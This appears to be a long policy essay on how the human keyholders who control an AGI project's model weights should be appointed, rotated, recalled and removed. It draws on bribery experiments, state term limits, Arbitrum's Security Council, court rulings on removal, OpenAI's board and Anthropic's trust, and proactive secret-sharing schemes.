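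Writers on AGI have said little about how long keyholders should serve. The evidence comes from bribery experiments, American state legislatures and a cryptocurrency network whose users elect its keyholders.

### Four devices

A fixed term limits how long a briber can profit from influence over a keyholder. Suppose an outsider spends $3 million and the first year of a keyholder's term winning the keyholder's trust, and each later year of influence is worth $1 million to him. He makes $5 million if the term lasts nine years but loses $1 million if it lasts three. Short terms don't deter someone who needs only one vote, because a single vote to release a model's weights could be worth far more than $3 million.

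As the term runs out, the keyholder starts to think about his next job. If the president can reappoint him, he has a reason to please the president. A ban on reappointment removes that reason, but he still needs work, and an AI company could influence him by offering a well-paid post, even if it never mentions his vote. A good pension would make such offers less tempting, and the law could bar him for some years from working for companies that his decisions affected.

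A ban on further terms also removes a reward for good conduct. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used audits of Brazilian municipalities to show that mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27% less money than mayors who could not. *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2022) found that about 6,000 American state legislators sponsored fewer bills and missed more votes once they could no longer seek re-election. But voters decided whether these politicians stayed in office. A keyholder who hopes to be reappointed by a president has a reason to please the president, so the ban makes more sense for appointed keyholders than for elected ones.

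Staggered terms, which end at different times, make collusion harder to sustain. If nine keyholders serve nine-year terms, with one ending each year, any six conspirators lose a member within four years, because only three other people can leave before them. With three-year terms, three ending each year, the conspirators lose a member within two years. Each time, they have to recruit a replacement who might expose them.

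Random reassignment of duties makes it hard for a briber to know whom to approach. A project could keep a pool of 27 keyholders and draw nine of them for each major decision, much as some courts assign judges to cases. If a step needed six of the nine votes, a briber who had bought six of the 27 keyholders would have all six on the panel about once in 3,500 draws. He would need to buy 17 to have a better than even chance of forcing the step. The project would have to keep the draw secret until shortly before the vote. It would also have to trust 27 people with its secrets, though Harris and Harris want the controlling group to stay small.

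### How fast one leader could fill nine seats

Suppose one leader fills every vacancy and six of the nine keyholders must agree to a step. The table shows how long the leader would take to appoint six keyholders if nobody leaves early.

| Length of term | Vacancies | Time to name a blocking group of four | Time to name the six needed to act | Seats filled in eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 years | One every two years | 8 years | 12 years | 4 |
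| 9 years | One a year | 4 years | 6 years | 8 |
| 9 years, all ending together | Nine every nine years | Up to 9 years | Up to 9 years | None or 9 |
| 3 years | Three a year | 2 years | 2 years | 9 |

If terms are evenly staggered, a leader can name six keyholders in about two-thirds of a keyholder's term, whatever its length. Cutting the term from nine years to three gives a briber a third as much time with each keyholder, but it also lets a leader take control in a third of the time. Keyholders' terms would have to be longer than 12 years to stop a president who serves eight years from naming six of them.

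When keyholders leave early, a president can appoint a majority of them sooner than staggered terms are meant to allow. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve have 14-year terms, one ending every two years, so a president should fill two seats in four years. But governors often resign early, and President Trump, in his first term, and President Biden each appointed four new governors, a majority of the board. A replacement keyholder should at least serve only the rest of the departed member's term, so that the seat next opens on its original date.

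Dividing the power to appoint keyholders protects better than lengthening their terms. France's Constitutional Council has nine appointed members, who serve nine years and cannot be reappointed. Every three years three of them leave, and the presidents of the republic, the National Assembly and the Senate each name one successor. No appointer ever has more than three members, which is one too few to block an action that needs six of nine votes. Two appointers' members could together approve such an action, however, and the same party may hold both offices. Raising the threshold to seven would prevent any two appointers' members from acting alone, but it would also let any one appointer's three members block every action.

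Term length matters less in a nine-state project, where each government chooses its own keyholder, than on an American board whose members the president nominates.

The rules must also cover what happens when a term ends and nobody has named a successor. If the seat stays empty, a leader can obstruct the group by leaving seats vacant. With three of nine seats empty, a rule that requires six members to agree requires all the remaining members to agree. If the old member stays on, a leader can keep a friendly one indefinitely. The US Federal Election Commission has had both problems. It needs four of its six members to act, and it lost its quorum in 2019 and again in 2025. Its members may serve only one six-year term but can stay until a successor arrives. Ellen Weintraub's term ended in 2007, and she was still serving when President Trump removed her in 2025. A better rule would let a different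 appointer fill any seat that has been empty for a month or two.

Staggered terms offer no protection at the start, when somebody has to name all nine keyholders at once. Even if some of them begin with shortened terms, the founding keyholders could force a step without any newcomer's agreement until the end of the second year under the three-year schedule, and until the end of the fourth under the nine-year one. If a project reached AGI within a year or two, the founding keyholders would make most of the important decisions.

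### Changing the keys along with the keyholders

Keyholders must not be able to use their keys after they leave. If each keyholder signs orders with a separate private key, the project only has to remove the departing keyholder's public key from its list. Secret sharing, in which each keyholder has a share of the key that unlocks the weights, is harder to update because a departing keyholder may have copied their share.

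In *Proactive secret sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues showed how keyholders can replace all their shares at regular intervals without changing the key. In the earlier example, the key was 7 and the keyholders had the shares 11, 15 and 19, which lie on the line y = 7 + 4x. To refresh them, the keyholders add a random line through the origin, say y = x. The new shares, 12, 17 and 22, lie on y = 7 + 5x, which still meets the vertical axis at 7.

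Suppose a thief copied the first keyholder's share before the refresh and the second keyholder's share after it. The line through these shares, 11 and 17, meets the axis at 5, which is the wrong key. Because the thief does not know the random slope, he learns nothing about the right key from these two shares. Each keyholder picks a random line through zero and sends every colleague the value for that colleague's share. Everybody then adds up the values received, so no single keyholder chooses the line that they add.

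When shares are refreshed periodically, a thief must collect enough of them between two refreshes. Herzberg and colleagues point out that refreshing the shares of a five-year secret every week cuts the thief's time from five years to one week. But a keyholder who has taken a bribe receives a new share like everybody else. The scheme assumes that somebody can detect an intruder on a computer and remove him, for instance by rebooting it, and the equivalent for a corrupt keyholder is to replace him.

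Simply handing a share to a successor is unsafe. In an example from Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019), any three of five shares rebuild the key, and an attacker controls two keyholders before a handover and two after it. The attacker starts with two shares and gains a third if one of his new keyholders inherits a share from an honest keyholder who is leaving. He can then rebuild the key, although he never controlled more than two keyholders in either group.

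*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by giving the new group fresh shares and temporarily raising the number needed to recover the key. In the example, the number rises from three to five during the handover, so four shares would not be enough. With nine keyholders and a normal threshold of five, recovering the key during the handover would take all nine shares. The new group can be a different size and need not include anyone from the old one. Oasis, a blockchain project, has included periodic handovers of this kind in a design for managing keys.

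Both schemes assume that fewer than half of the keyholders are corrupt in any period, and *CHURP* assumes this of both the old and new groups. With nine keyholders, up to four can be corrupt, which suits a five-of-nine rule. If six are needed, at most three can be corrupt, or there will be too few honest keyholders to recover the key.

The keyholders must also erase their old shares. Because the key has not changed, six people who kept copies from the same week could rebuild it years after they left, and nobody can prove that he has kept no copy. Staggered terms reduce this danger if the project refreshes the shares at every handover. Nine keyholders who leave on the same day take a complete set with them, but the final shares of six who retire in different years cannot be combined, so those six could rebuild the key only if they had also kept older shares. The project could also encrypt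 the weights under a new key and destroy the old files, but that would not stop anyone who had already copied the files and could still recover the old key.

### Bribery experiments with rotating officials

After the German government ordered regular rotation of staff in sensitive posts, Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn (*Staff Rotation*, 1999; published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*). Students played 30 rounds as firms or officials, with instructions that never mentioned bribery. In each round, a firm could pay a small fee to offer an official between one and nine talers, the game's currency. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount offered, and both players ran a 0.3% risk of losing all their earnings.

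The official then made an honest or a manipulated decision. The honest one gave the firm and the official 36 talers each. The manipulated one gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took three talers from each of the 16 other participants. The official therefore lost six talers by keeping her side of the bargain, which made sense only if she wanted to return a favour or expected more bribes later.

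Abbink ran three sessions with 18 students each, randomly pairing those who played firms with those who played officials in every round. He compared them with 18 pairs from an earlier experiment who had stayed together for all 30 rounds. With rotation, the average offer was 44% lower (1.65 talers, down from 2.93), and the share of manipulated decisions was two-thirds lower (14.3%, down from 43.3%).

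With rotation, firms offered less in bribes, and more officials took the money and then decided honestly. Officials did not become noticeably more likely to refuse a bribe. Rotation worked by making firms and officials less able to rely on each other.

Rotation also seems to reduce corruption when officials keep their promises to return favours. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes.

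These results support random reassignment much more than term limits. The officials in the experiment had a new, anonymous partner after every decision, while a keyholder with a three-year term would vote many times under his own name. The stakes were also lower in the experiment. Abbink's students earned about 36 marks on average, but someone who wants a model's weights might offer a keyholder so much in one bribe that he would never need another.

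### Who gained power when states limited legislators' terms

Sixteen American states limit how long legislators may serve. Supporters hoped this would break the ties between long-serving politicians and lobbyists. Critics feared inexperienced legislators would lose power to governors, staff and lobbyists.

Term limits on state legislators seem to give governors more power. For *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006), Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and compared states with and without limits. Term limits hardly changed what kind of people won office, but legislators in states with limits reported that governors and government agencies had more influence, and party leaders and committee chairs less. They also said they paid less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns. The survey records legislators' impressions,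 but *Adapting to Term Limits* (Cain and Kousser, 2004) found a similar shift in behaviour in California, where the legislature became less likely to change the governor's budget and supervised the executive less.

The evidence on how term limits affect lobbyists is mixed. *Institutional Change in American Politics* (2007) compared six states that had limits with three that did not, and found that lobbyists had to work harder because the legislators they knew kept leaving. But *Implementing Term Limits* (Sarbaugh-Thompson and Thompson, 2017), drawing on 14 years of interviews with Michigan legislators, concluded that new members relied more on lobbyists for information. Term limits can thus weaken legislators' ties to particular lobbyists while making them more dependent on lobbyists in general. Legislative staff also gained influence in some states, though less clearly than governors did.

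California and Michigan later relaxed their term limits. Michigan had allowed six years in the lower house and eight in the upper. Since 2022 it has allowed 12 years in total, and a member may serve all 12 in one chamber.

Rotating keyholders would probably shift power towards the project's director and the permanent technical staff who write the briefings, making keyholders easier to manipulate. The effect could be stronger than in state legislatures, where even the strictest term limits allow six years in a chamber and new members can consult the press, universities and former legislators. A new keyholder could discuss classified safety evidence with almost no one outside the project.

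### Arbitrum's elected keyholders

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has a Security Council of 12 keyholders who serve staggered terms. Nine must sign before the council can change the network's software. Emergency changes take effect at once and the council explains them afterwards; other changes have a waiting period. In 2026 the council froze more than 30,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, after an exploit, and the companies behind the recovery effort had to ask the network's voters to release it, according to the bulletin *19 May, 2026* (2026).

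*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, from the Arbitrum Foundation, sets out the current rules. Each year, holders of the network's ARB tokens elect six members to two-year terms. Members may stand for re-election any number of times. No more than three should come from one organisation, because four could block a decision.

Until 2026 there was an election every six months, and members served for one year. *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) proposed doubling the terms, mainly to reduce fatigue among voters and candidates. The change also slows packing. Anyone who wins every seat in one election gets six, two more than a blocking group needs, but can't reach nine until the next election, which is now 12 months away instead of six.

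The change also lengthened the terms of people already in office, by six months for one half of the council and by a year for the other. They had agreed to this possibility when they stood for election, and one member who also controlled votes abstained because of the conflict of interest. The proposal's sponsors also dropped an earlier idea that would have let sitting members skip the first round of voting. Keyholders trying to hold on to power could still extend their own terms in the same way, so a project that limits terms should apply any extension only to people who take office later.

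Few votes decide who sits on the council. In the election that ended on 3 May 2026, the six winners received between 20.8 and 25.2 million votes each, as BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* reports. EtherWorld's *Arbitrum Security Council Election* (2025) put 0.2% of the eligible tokens at about 9.4 million, which implies an electorate of roughly 4.7 billion tokens. Each winner therefore had the support of about half of one percent. Together the six received 2.9%, and since none of the five losers can have had more votes than the last winner, all 11 candidates received at most 5.1%. (Late votes count for less, so the true turnout may have been somewhat higher.)

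Voting power was also concentrated. When token holders voted on the longer terms in August, 27 delegates, who vote with tokens that others have entrusted to them, cast about 148 million votes, more than all six winners had received in the spring.

An outsider could even buy the votes. To win four of the six seats in the spring election, his candidates would have needed to beat the third-placed winner, which would have taken about 87 million tokens. At early September's price of 9.5 cents, that many tokens would cost about $8 million, and he could sell them afterwards. Buying so many would push up the price and might alarm other voters, and his candidates would still have to pass the foundation's checks. But $8 million is a small sum for a veto over a whole network's software. A project that let the public elect its keyholders would need one vote per person and a much higher turnout.

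Regular elections have not replaced many people either. Four of the six winners in May were already on the council. They may well have been the best candidates, since few people have the necessary skills, but long service also gives outsiders time to build relationships with them. A commenter in the forum thread *March 2026 Security Council Election* (2026) noticed that several candidates sold security audits to the network.

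The Security Council of ENS, a naming service on Ethereum, can cancel malicious proposals. *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council* set the whole council's power to expire after two years, to prevent permanent central power. As that date approached in 2026, *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council* proposed electing an eight-member successor. A power with an expiry date can still be renewed, but its supporters have to win another vote.

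### How long keyholders should serve

Technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, which weakens the argument that long terms preserve expertise. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a keyholder who took office when AI could do one-hour tasks would leave three years later when it could do 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work. His original training would be of little use by then.

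Some of what keyholders learn stays useful for years, such as which warnings the project ignored before, which managers leave things out of briefings, and whom to ask for a second opinion. Newcomers are easier to manipulate because they don't know these things. If learning them takes a year and terms are staggered, three of nine keyholders are always still learning under three-year terms, but only one is under nine-year terms. The project can shorten this period by letting successors attend meetings and read the files for a few months before they can vote. It should also give keyholders their own technical staff, whom the project's director cannot hire or dismiss, though this permanent staff would then become a target for anyone who wants to influence the keyholders.

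Non-renewable three-year terms for nine keyholders, with three ending each year, seem reasonable if three independent appointers each fill one seat a year. Six keyholders would always have at least a year's experience, and a briber would have limited time with each one. If one leader fills every seat, the same schedule would give him control in two years. Nine-year terms would then be safer, even though they give a briber more time with each keyholder.

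Rotation should not interrupt a decision. The keyholders who have heard a safety case should vote on it before they leave, because otherwise a leader could wait for a sceptic's term to end and ask again. They may stay past the end of their terms to do so, but only up to a fixed limit. If an emergency lasts only hours, the keyholders already in office have to handle it. Term limits also cannot immediately remove a keyholder whom the others discover has taken a bribe.

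## Recall and removal of keyholders

Recall allows someone to remove a keyholder before the term ends, for instance after discovering a bribe. It also creates another way to capture the group, because a keyholder has to care what the person who can remove him wants, even if someone else appointed him. Harris and Harris asked how a project could keep its removal mechanism from being compromised, and none of the AGI proposals described so far answers that question.

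### Who could remove a keyholder

| Who decides | Usual grounds | Time in a known case | Whom the keyholders would have to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Any reason, or only proven misconduct | Six weeks in Britain, 19 months in California | Whoever can organise a campaign |
| The legislature | Serious wrongdoing | 11 days to suspend South Korea's president | The majority party |
| A court | A breach of law or duty | 111 more days to remove him for good | The judges |
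| Fellow keyholders | Whatever their rules allow | One meeting at OpenAI | The majority of the group |
| The appointer | Any reason, unless the law limits it | One letter from the US president | The appointer |

The grounds for removing a keyholder matter as much as who has the power to do it. A president who may dismiss keyholders for any reason can tell them how to vote, and firing one may be enough to make the others comply. Keyholders can safely disagree with him if he must first prove a serious breach of duty to an independent judge. But proving a breach takes time, and a corrupt keyholder could keep voting in the meantime.

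The power to remove keyholders is much less dangerous when nine parties each control one seat than when one party controls all nine. In a nine-state project, Germany could dismiss a German keyholder who ignored its instructions, but this would give Germany only the one vote it was meant to have. If a step needs six of the nine keys, a leader who can remove six keyholders can force it, and one who can remove four can block it.

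Keyholders could also have the power to remove one another. Suppose a decision needs six of nine votes, but five keyholders can expel a colleague and those who remain choose the replacement. Five conspirators could then replace an opponent with an ally and have the six votes they need. Expelling someone should therefore also take at least six votes. But then any four captured keyholders can protect one another. Keyholders can remove up to three corrupt colleagues themselves, but someone outside the group has to be able to remove four or more.

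### Suspending first and deciding later

South Korea separates suspension from removal. The National Assembly impeached President Yoon on 14 December 2024, 11 days after he declared martial law, and his powers passed to the prime minister that day. The Constitutional Court then heard the evidence and removed him on 4 April 2025.

The same procedure also suspended the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, who was then acting president. The opposition majority impeached him on 27 December, and the court cleared and reinstated him 87 days later. A group that takes a few weeks to decide whether to release an AGI model could make several such decisions while waiting for a similar verdict.

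Suspensions of keyholders should expire after a week or two unless a court extends them. They must also leave unchanged the number of votes needed to approve a step. Suppose a step needs two-thirds of the keyholders in office, and a simple majority can suspend a colleague. Five conspirators out of nine would be one vote short of the required six, but they could suspend two of their four opponents. Seven keyholders would remain, and two-thirds of seven, rounded up, is five. If the rule always required six votes, the conspirators would still be one short after the suspensions.

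Suspension can still help a faction obstruct. If a step needs the votes of six of the nine keyholders, three captured keyholders cannot block it by refusing, but if they can suspend one colleague, only five others are left to vote for it. Requiring four votes for a suspension avoids this problem, since four keyholders can already block a step by refusing. Because suspensions can leave too few voters, an emergency halt should never depend on finding six keyholders still in office.

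### Popular recalls in California, Taiwan and Britain

Popular recalls are usually too slow for AGI decisions. The times in the table run from when organisers gave notice of their petition in California, when campaigners submitted the first petitions in Taiwan, and when the petition opened for signature in Britain.

| Target | Start | End | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor Gray Davis, California | February 2003 | 7 October 2003 | 8 months | Removed with 55% in favour |
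| Governor Gavin Newsom, California | February 2020 | 14 September 2021 | 19 months | Survived with 62% against removal |
| 24 Taiwanese legislators | 3 February 2025 | 26 July 2025 | Nearly 6 months | All survived |
| 7 more Taiwanese legislators | 3 February 2025 | 23 August 2025 | Over 6 months | All survived |
| Ian Paisley, UK | 8 August 2018 | 19 September 2018 | 6 weeks | Survived |
| Fiona Onasanya, UK | 19 March 2019 | 1 May 2019 | 6 weeks | Removed |
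| Chris Davies, UK | 9 May 2019 | 20 June 2019 | 6 weeks | Removed |
| Margaret Ferrier, UK | 20 June 2023 | 31 July 2023 | 6 weeks | Removed |
| Peter Bone, UK | 8 November 2023 | 19 December 2023 | 6 weeks | Removed |
| Scott Benton, UK | 12 March 2024 | 25 March 2024 | 2 weeks | Seat vacated before the petition closed |

California's voters can recall a governor for any reason. The campaign to recall Gray Davis, a Democrat, began only three months after he won re-election, and a Republican congressman, Darrell Issa, paid for much of the signature gathering. Republicans also supported the campaign to recall Gavin Newsom, which got four extra months when a judge extended the deadline because of the pandemic. Between 1913 and 2021, Californians started 179 recalls of state officials, of which 11 reached the ballot and six succeeded.

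Taiwan's recall campaign had both a constitutional and a party motive. International IDEA's *Opposition legislators face massive civil society driven recall votes* (2025) reports that civil society groups started the petitions in response to bills passed by the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), and its allies, which paralysed the Constitutional Court and brought unprecedented budget cuts. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party also stood to gain, since it could win a majority if at least six KMT legislators lost their seats and it then won the by-elections, according to WYSU (2025), an American public radio station. The KMT called the campaign retaliation and tried to recall 15 of the ruling party's legislators, but did not collect enough valid signatures.

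A recall in Taiwan succeeds only if supporters outnumber opponents and make up at least a quarter of eligible voters. Focus Taiwan (2025) reports that 25 recalls, including one of a mayor, went to a vote on 26 July. Only seven reached that quarter, and opponents outnumbered supporters in all seven. Kuo (2025) reports that nine of the KMT legislators received more votes than at their election the year before. Two weeks before the July votes, 67% of voters in Nantou County wanted to remove a ruling-party councillor, but she stayed because turnout was only 32%, which left supporters of the recall short of a quarter of eligible voters.

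Britain allows a recall petition only after an official finding of misconduct. The Hansard Society's *First use of the Recall of MPs Act* lists the three conditions set by the *Recall of MPs Act 2015*: a prison sentence, a conviction for false expenses claims, or suspension from the House of Commons for at least 10 sitting days or 14 calendar days. The MP loses the seat if 10% of local voters sign within six weeks, but may stand in the by-election. Of the five petitions in the table that ran their full course, four succeeded. The petition against Paisley fell 444 signatures short, according to PoliticsHome's *Parliament should be proud of the Recall of MPs Act*. Blackpool Council's *Recall petition* records that the sixth ended early when Benton's seat became vacant.

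Britain's recall success rate owes a lot to its low bar, since a petition removes the MP without a vote. In Taiwan, campaigners need signatures from 10% of eligible voters to hold a recall vote, and they got them in all 31 legislators' districts. Under British rules without the misconduct test, those signatures alone would have removed all 31. The misconduct test therefore keeps parties from using British recall simply to unseat opponents.

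Parties still have some influence under the test. Another party won the seat in three of the four by-elections that followed successful petitions. MPs also vote on their colleagues' suspensions, so a majority can protect its own members. In November 2021, Conservatives voted to put off a 30-day suspension of Owen Paterson, who had broken lobbying rules. They gave way the next day after a public outcry, and he resigned.

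Establishing misconduct can also take far longer than collecting signatures. Ferrier's breach of Covid rules became public in October 2020, but the Commons did not suspend her until June 2023. She lost her seat almost three years after the breach came to light.

Arbitrum is the closest case with real keyholders. Its constitution, as adopted in 2023, allowed nine of the 12 members of its Security Council to remove a colleague. Token holders could also remove a member if five-sixths of the votes cast were in favour and the total votes cast came to at least 10% of all eligible tokens. That minimum is about 470 million votes, nearly 19 times what the most popular candidate received in the May 2026 election. The high threshold protects members from a hostile campaign, but it also makes a corrupt member much harder to remove than to elect.

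Voters would know even less about an AGI keyholder than about a legislator, particularly if the evidence were secret. Published votes could show that a keyholder helped make a model obey one person, but not that someone paid him to do it. A popular recall of keyholders should therefore follow Britain's system for recalling MPs and require a finding from an independent investigator or court that the governing party cannot overrule.

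### What Trump v. Slaughter means for a federal project

For 91 years, American law let Congress keep a president from directing the members of an independent board. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because they disagreed about policy. After Humphrey died soon afterwards, his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress could limit the grounds for removing a commissioner to inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Congress gave many other boards similar protection.

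The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this precedent in later cases and overruled it in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had fired the two Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court upheld Slaughter's removal by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it for him.

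The ruling concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar bodies at will. One of these bodies is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is one of Hastings-Woodhouse's two models for appointing her board. Its members had the same protection as the FTC's, and Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

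A board that decides whether a federal project may train or use an AGI would almost certainly exercise executive power. Congress could still limit the president's power to remove members of a body that only investigates and reports to Congress, because the Supreme Court distinguished that work from executing the law. Under current law, then, Congress probably could not give the same protection to an American official who holds a key.

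The Court made one exception the same day. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, on 25 August 2025, alleging that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court voted five to four to uphold the governors' protection from removal without cause, because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of two early national banks that were free of presidential control. An AGI board has no comparable tradition to justify protecting its members in the same way.

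Cook's case still offers a model for removing keyholders in countries that can protect them. The Court held that the president must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing, before removing her. Judges can also keep her in office while she sues, as a district court did for Cook 15 days after Trump's letter. Slaughter, by contrast, was out of office for most of the 15 months it took to decide her case. But the Court did not decide whether the alleged fraud was sufficient cause, and a president with many investigators may be able to find something in almost any keyholder's past.

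Removal at will also defeats staggered terms. With nine-year terms ending one at a time, a leader needs six years to appoint six of nine keyholders. If he can fire them, he only has to wait for the Senate to confirm their replacements. Removal at will also weakens party limits on membership. The FTC's statute allows at most three of its five members to come from one party, but the firings left it with two commissioners, both Republicans, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) concludes that the ruling effectively ends the bipartisan requirement.

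Congress could respond by setting a quorum or requiring a supermajority, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, though either might make an agency slow or unable to act. Suppose the law requires six of nine keyholders to agree, however many seats are empty. A president who fired four opponents would have five supporters left and could not get a step approved until the Senate confirmed a sixth. If the law instead required two-thirds of the keyholders in office, four of the remaining five could approve it. The law should also make the project stop when there are too few keyholders, because otherwise the president could free it from their control by firing them all.

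The majority in *Slaughter* also argued against sharing power, on the grounds that voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. Nine keyholders can blame one another, though a published record of their votes makes this harder. But the argument assumes that voters will get another chance to remove the president and that he will respect the result. Multi-key control is meant to guard against a president who uses an AGI to deny them that chance. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the ruling turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into a licence to defy them.

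### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not keep him out. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. By Monday, Microsoft had offered both men jobs, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal.

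Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return under a new initial board of three. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on. A law firm's review, which ended in March 2024, found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

No shareholder could fire OpenAI's directors, because the non-profit's board chose its own members. The employees and Microsoft forced them out by threatening a mass departure that would have left the board with little to govern. It could therefore be easier to remove a keyholder than a project leader whom the staff would follow. If an AGI did most of the staff's work, a threat to resign would be less effective, and whoever controlled the computers would have more power in a dispute.

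Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and replace the directors of the company that runs the business, although it owned only about 26% of the shares at the time. This gives the company's directors a clear outside supervisor. But when the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been judging themselves. The power to remove directors is a much stronger check when the people who hold it don't sit on the board they oversee.

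Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They elect some of its directors, and under the trust's design, the number they elect would grow in stages to a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so they can replace a colleague they no longer trust when the term ends, without a formal removal.

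Most changes to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust need the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without it. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, though Anthropic did not specify its size in its announcement. The company justified this failsafe by the experimental nature of the trust, which is reasonable, since a badly designed body with no outside check could do harm for years. But the failsafe leaves the final say with investors, whose interests the trust is supposed to balance. With enough votes, they could take away the trust's power to elect directors without removing a single trustee. An AGI project should therefore make it at least as hard to change its keyholders' powers as to remove the keyholders.

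### Cancelling a removed keyholder's share

A dismissed keyholder still has his share of the key and could combine it with those of five others to unlock the weights. The remaining keyholders have to cancel his share by replacing their own, as they would after an ordinary departure.

The key stays usable only if at least six keyholders remain and cooperate. The numbers below are for the case where every captured keyholder is dismissed and refuses to help.

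| Captured keyholders dismissed | Honest keyholders left | What those left can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 8 to 6 | Replace their shares and still use the key |
| 4 or 5 | 5 or 4 | Lock everybody out, including themselves |
| 6 or more | 3 or fewer | Nothing to stop the captured group from using the key |

If four keyholders are captured, the five honest ones can replace and erase their old shares, so the four can no longer unlock anything. But the five new shares are too few to recover the key, so the project would lose its weights unless it had another way to unlock them. If six are captured, they already have enough shares to recover the key and can ignore the dismissal.

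Dismissing only some members of a captured group may not help either. Suppose six keyholders conspire and a court identifies only one. If the other five secretly keep their old shares when the group switches to new ones, they and the dismissed keyholder can still recover the old key. The project would have to encrypt the weights under a new key, which would help only if nobody had copied the old files.

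Individual signatures avoid this problem, but somebody has to control the list of valid public keys. If changing the list takes six of the nine keyholders' signatures, four captured keyholders can block their own removal. If an administrator can change it alone, he can replace all nine keys with his own, which brings back control by one person.

A backup could help when there are too few honest keyholders. For example, three courts in different countries could each hold part of a recovery key that works only when combined with at least four keyholders' shares. This would let the five honest keyholders in the example recover the weights, but it would also give attackers another route to them. The project could also store each share in a guarded, tamper-resistant device. A court could then suspend a keyholder by ordering the guards to refuse him access, but whoever commanded the guards could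 also lock him out without a court order.

### Recall before and after a decision

Recall deters a keyholder only as much as he values the rest of his term. Suppose he earns $500,000 a year, serves for three years and has a one-in-two chance of losing his post if he takes a bribe. His expected loss is $750,000 on his first day and about $21,000 in his last month. Neither loss would deter him from accepting $10 million. He may also care about his reputation, but the law needs penalties that still apply after he leaves office, such as prison and the loss of his pension.

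Recall can also deter the wrong thing, by discouraging keyholders from refusing orders more than from taking bribes. For example, a keyholder may think he has a one-in-five chance of being caught if he takes a bribe, but that the president would certainly fire him for refusing an order.

Some evidence suggests that a misconduct test can discourage people from trying to stay in office. Queen Mary University of London's *Recall* counts more than ten cases in which British recall petitions began or MPs resigned because they expected one. Boris Johnson, for example, resigned in June 2023 after reading a draft report that found he had misled Parliament. It is harder to tell how many MPs behaved better because of the law, since there is no record of the misconduct it prevented.

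Recalling keyholders after a decision is useful only while somebody can still change the result. If the project withdraws a deployed model, new keyholders can reconsider the release. If keyholders remove a corrupt colleague after a change to the model specification, they could vote on the change again. A British-style recall petition could fit into the months available for such a change if an investigator had already established the facts.

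Dismissing the keyholders who voted to publish the weights would not undo the publication, so the project could wait four weeks between the vote and the release. If six keyholders voted for release and, during the wait, a court suspended one of them for taking a bribe, only five valid votes would remain and the release would lapse. An opponent could try to stop a sound release with a false accusation, but the keyholders could vote again once the court had cleared their colleague or someone had replaced him.

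A cyberattack that lasts hours would be over before an official could be suspended, let alone recalled. The threat of losing office afterwards might restrain an official with delegated authority to order such an attack, but it does little if the attack would also leave no one able to remove him.

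## Citizens chosen by lot as keyholders

Sortition is most effective against packing, because a president who could otherwise appoint and dismiss keyholders to fill the group with allies can't decide who wins a fair lottery. It also removes the hope of reappointment, which can make an official obedient. But citizens would still depend on other people, or on AI, to explain the evidence to them, and their keys would not check officials if the voting rule let officials act without them.

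### From invitation to draw

A single draw from the whole population would give everyone the same chance of becoming a keyholder, but many of those drawn would refuse to serve. Organisers of citizens' assemblies therefore work in stages. According to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), the organisers first invite a large random sample of the population, and the people willing to take part form a pool of volunteers. The organisers set quotas, for example that a panel of 100 must have exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree. A computer then draws a panel that meets all the quotas.

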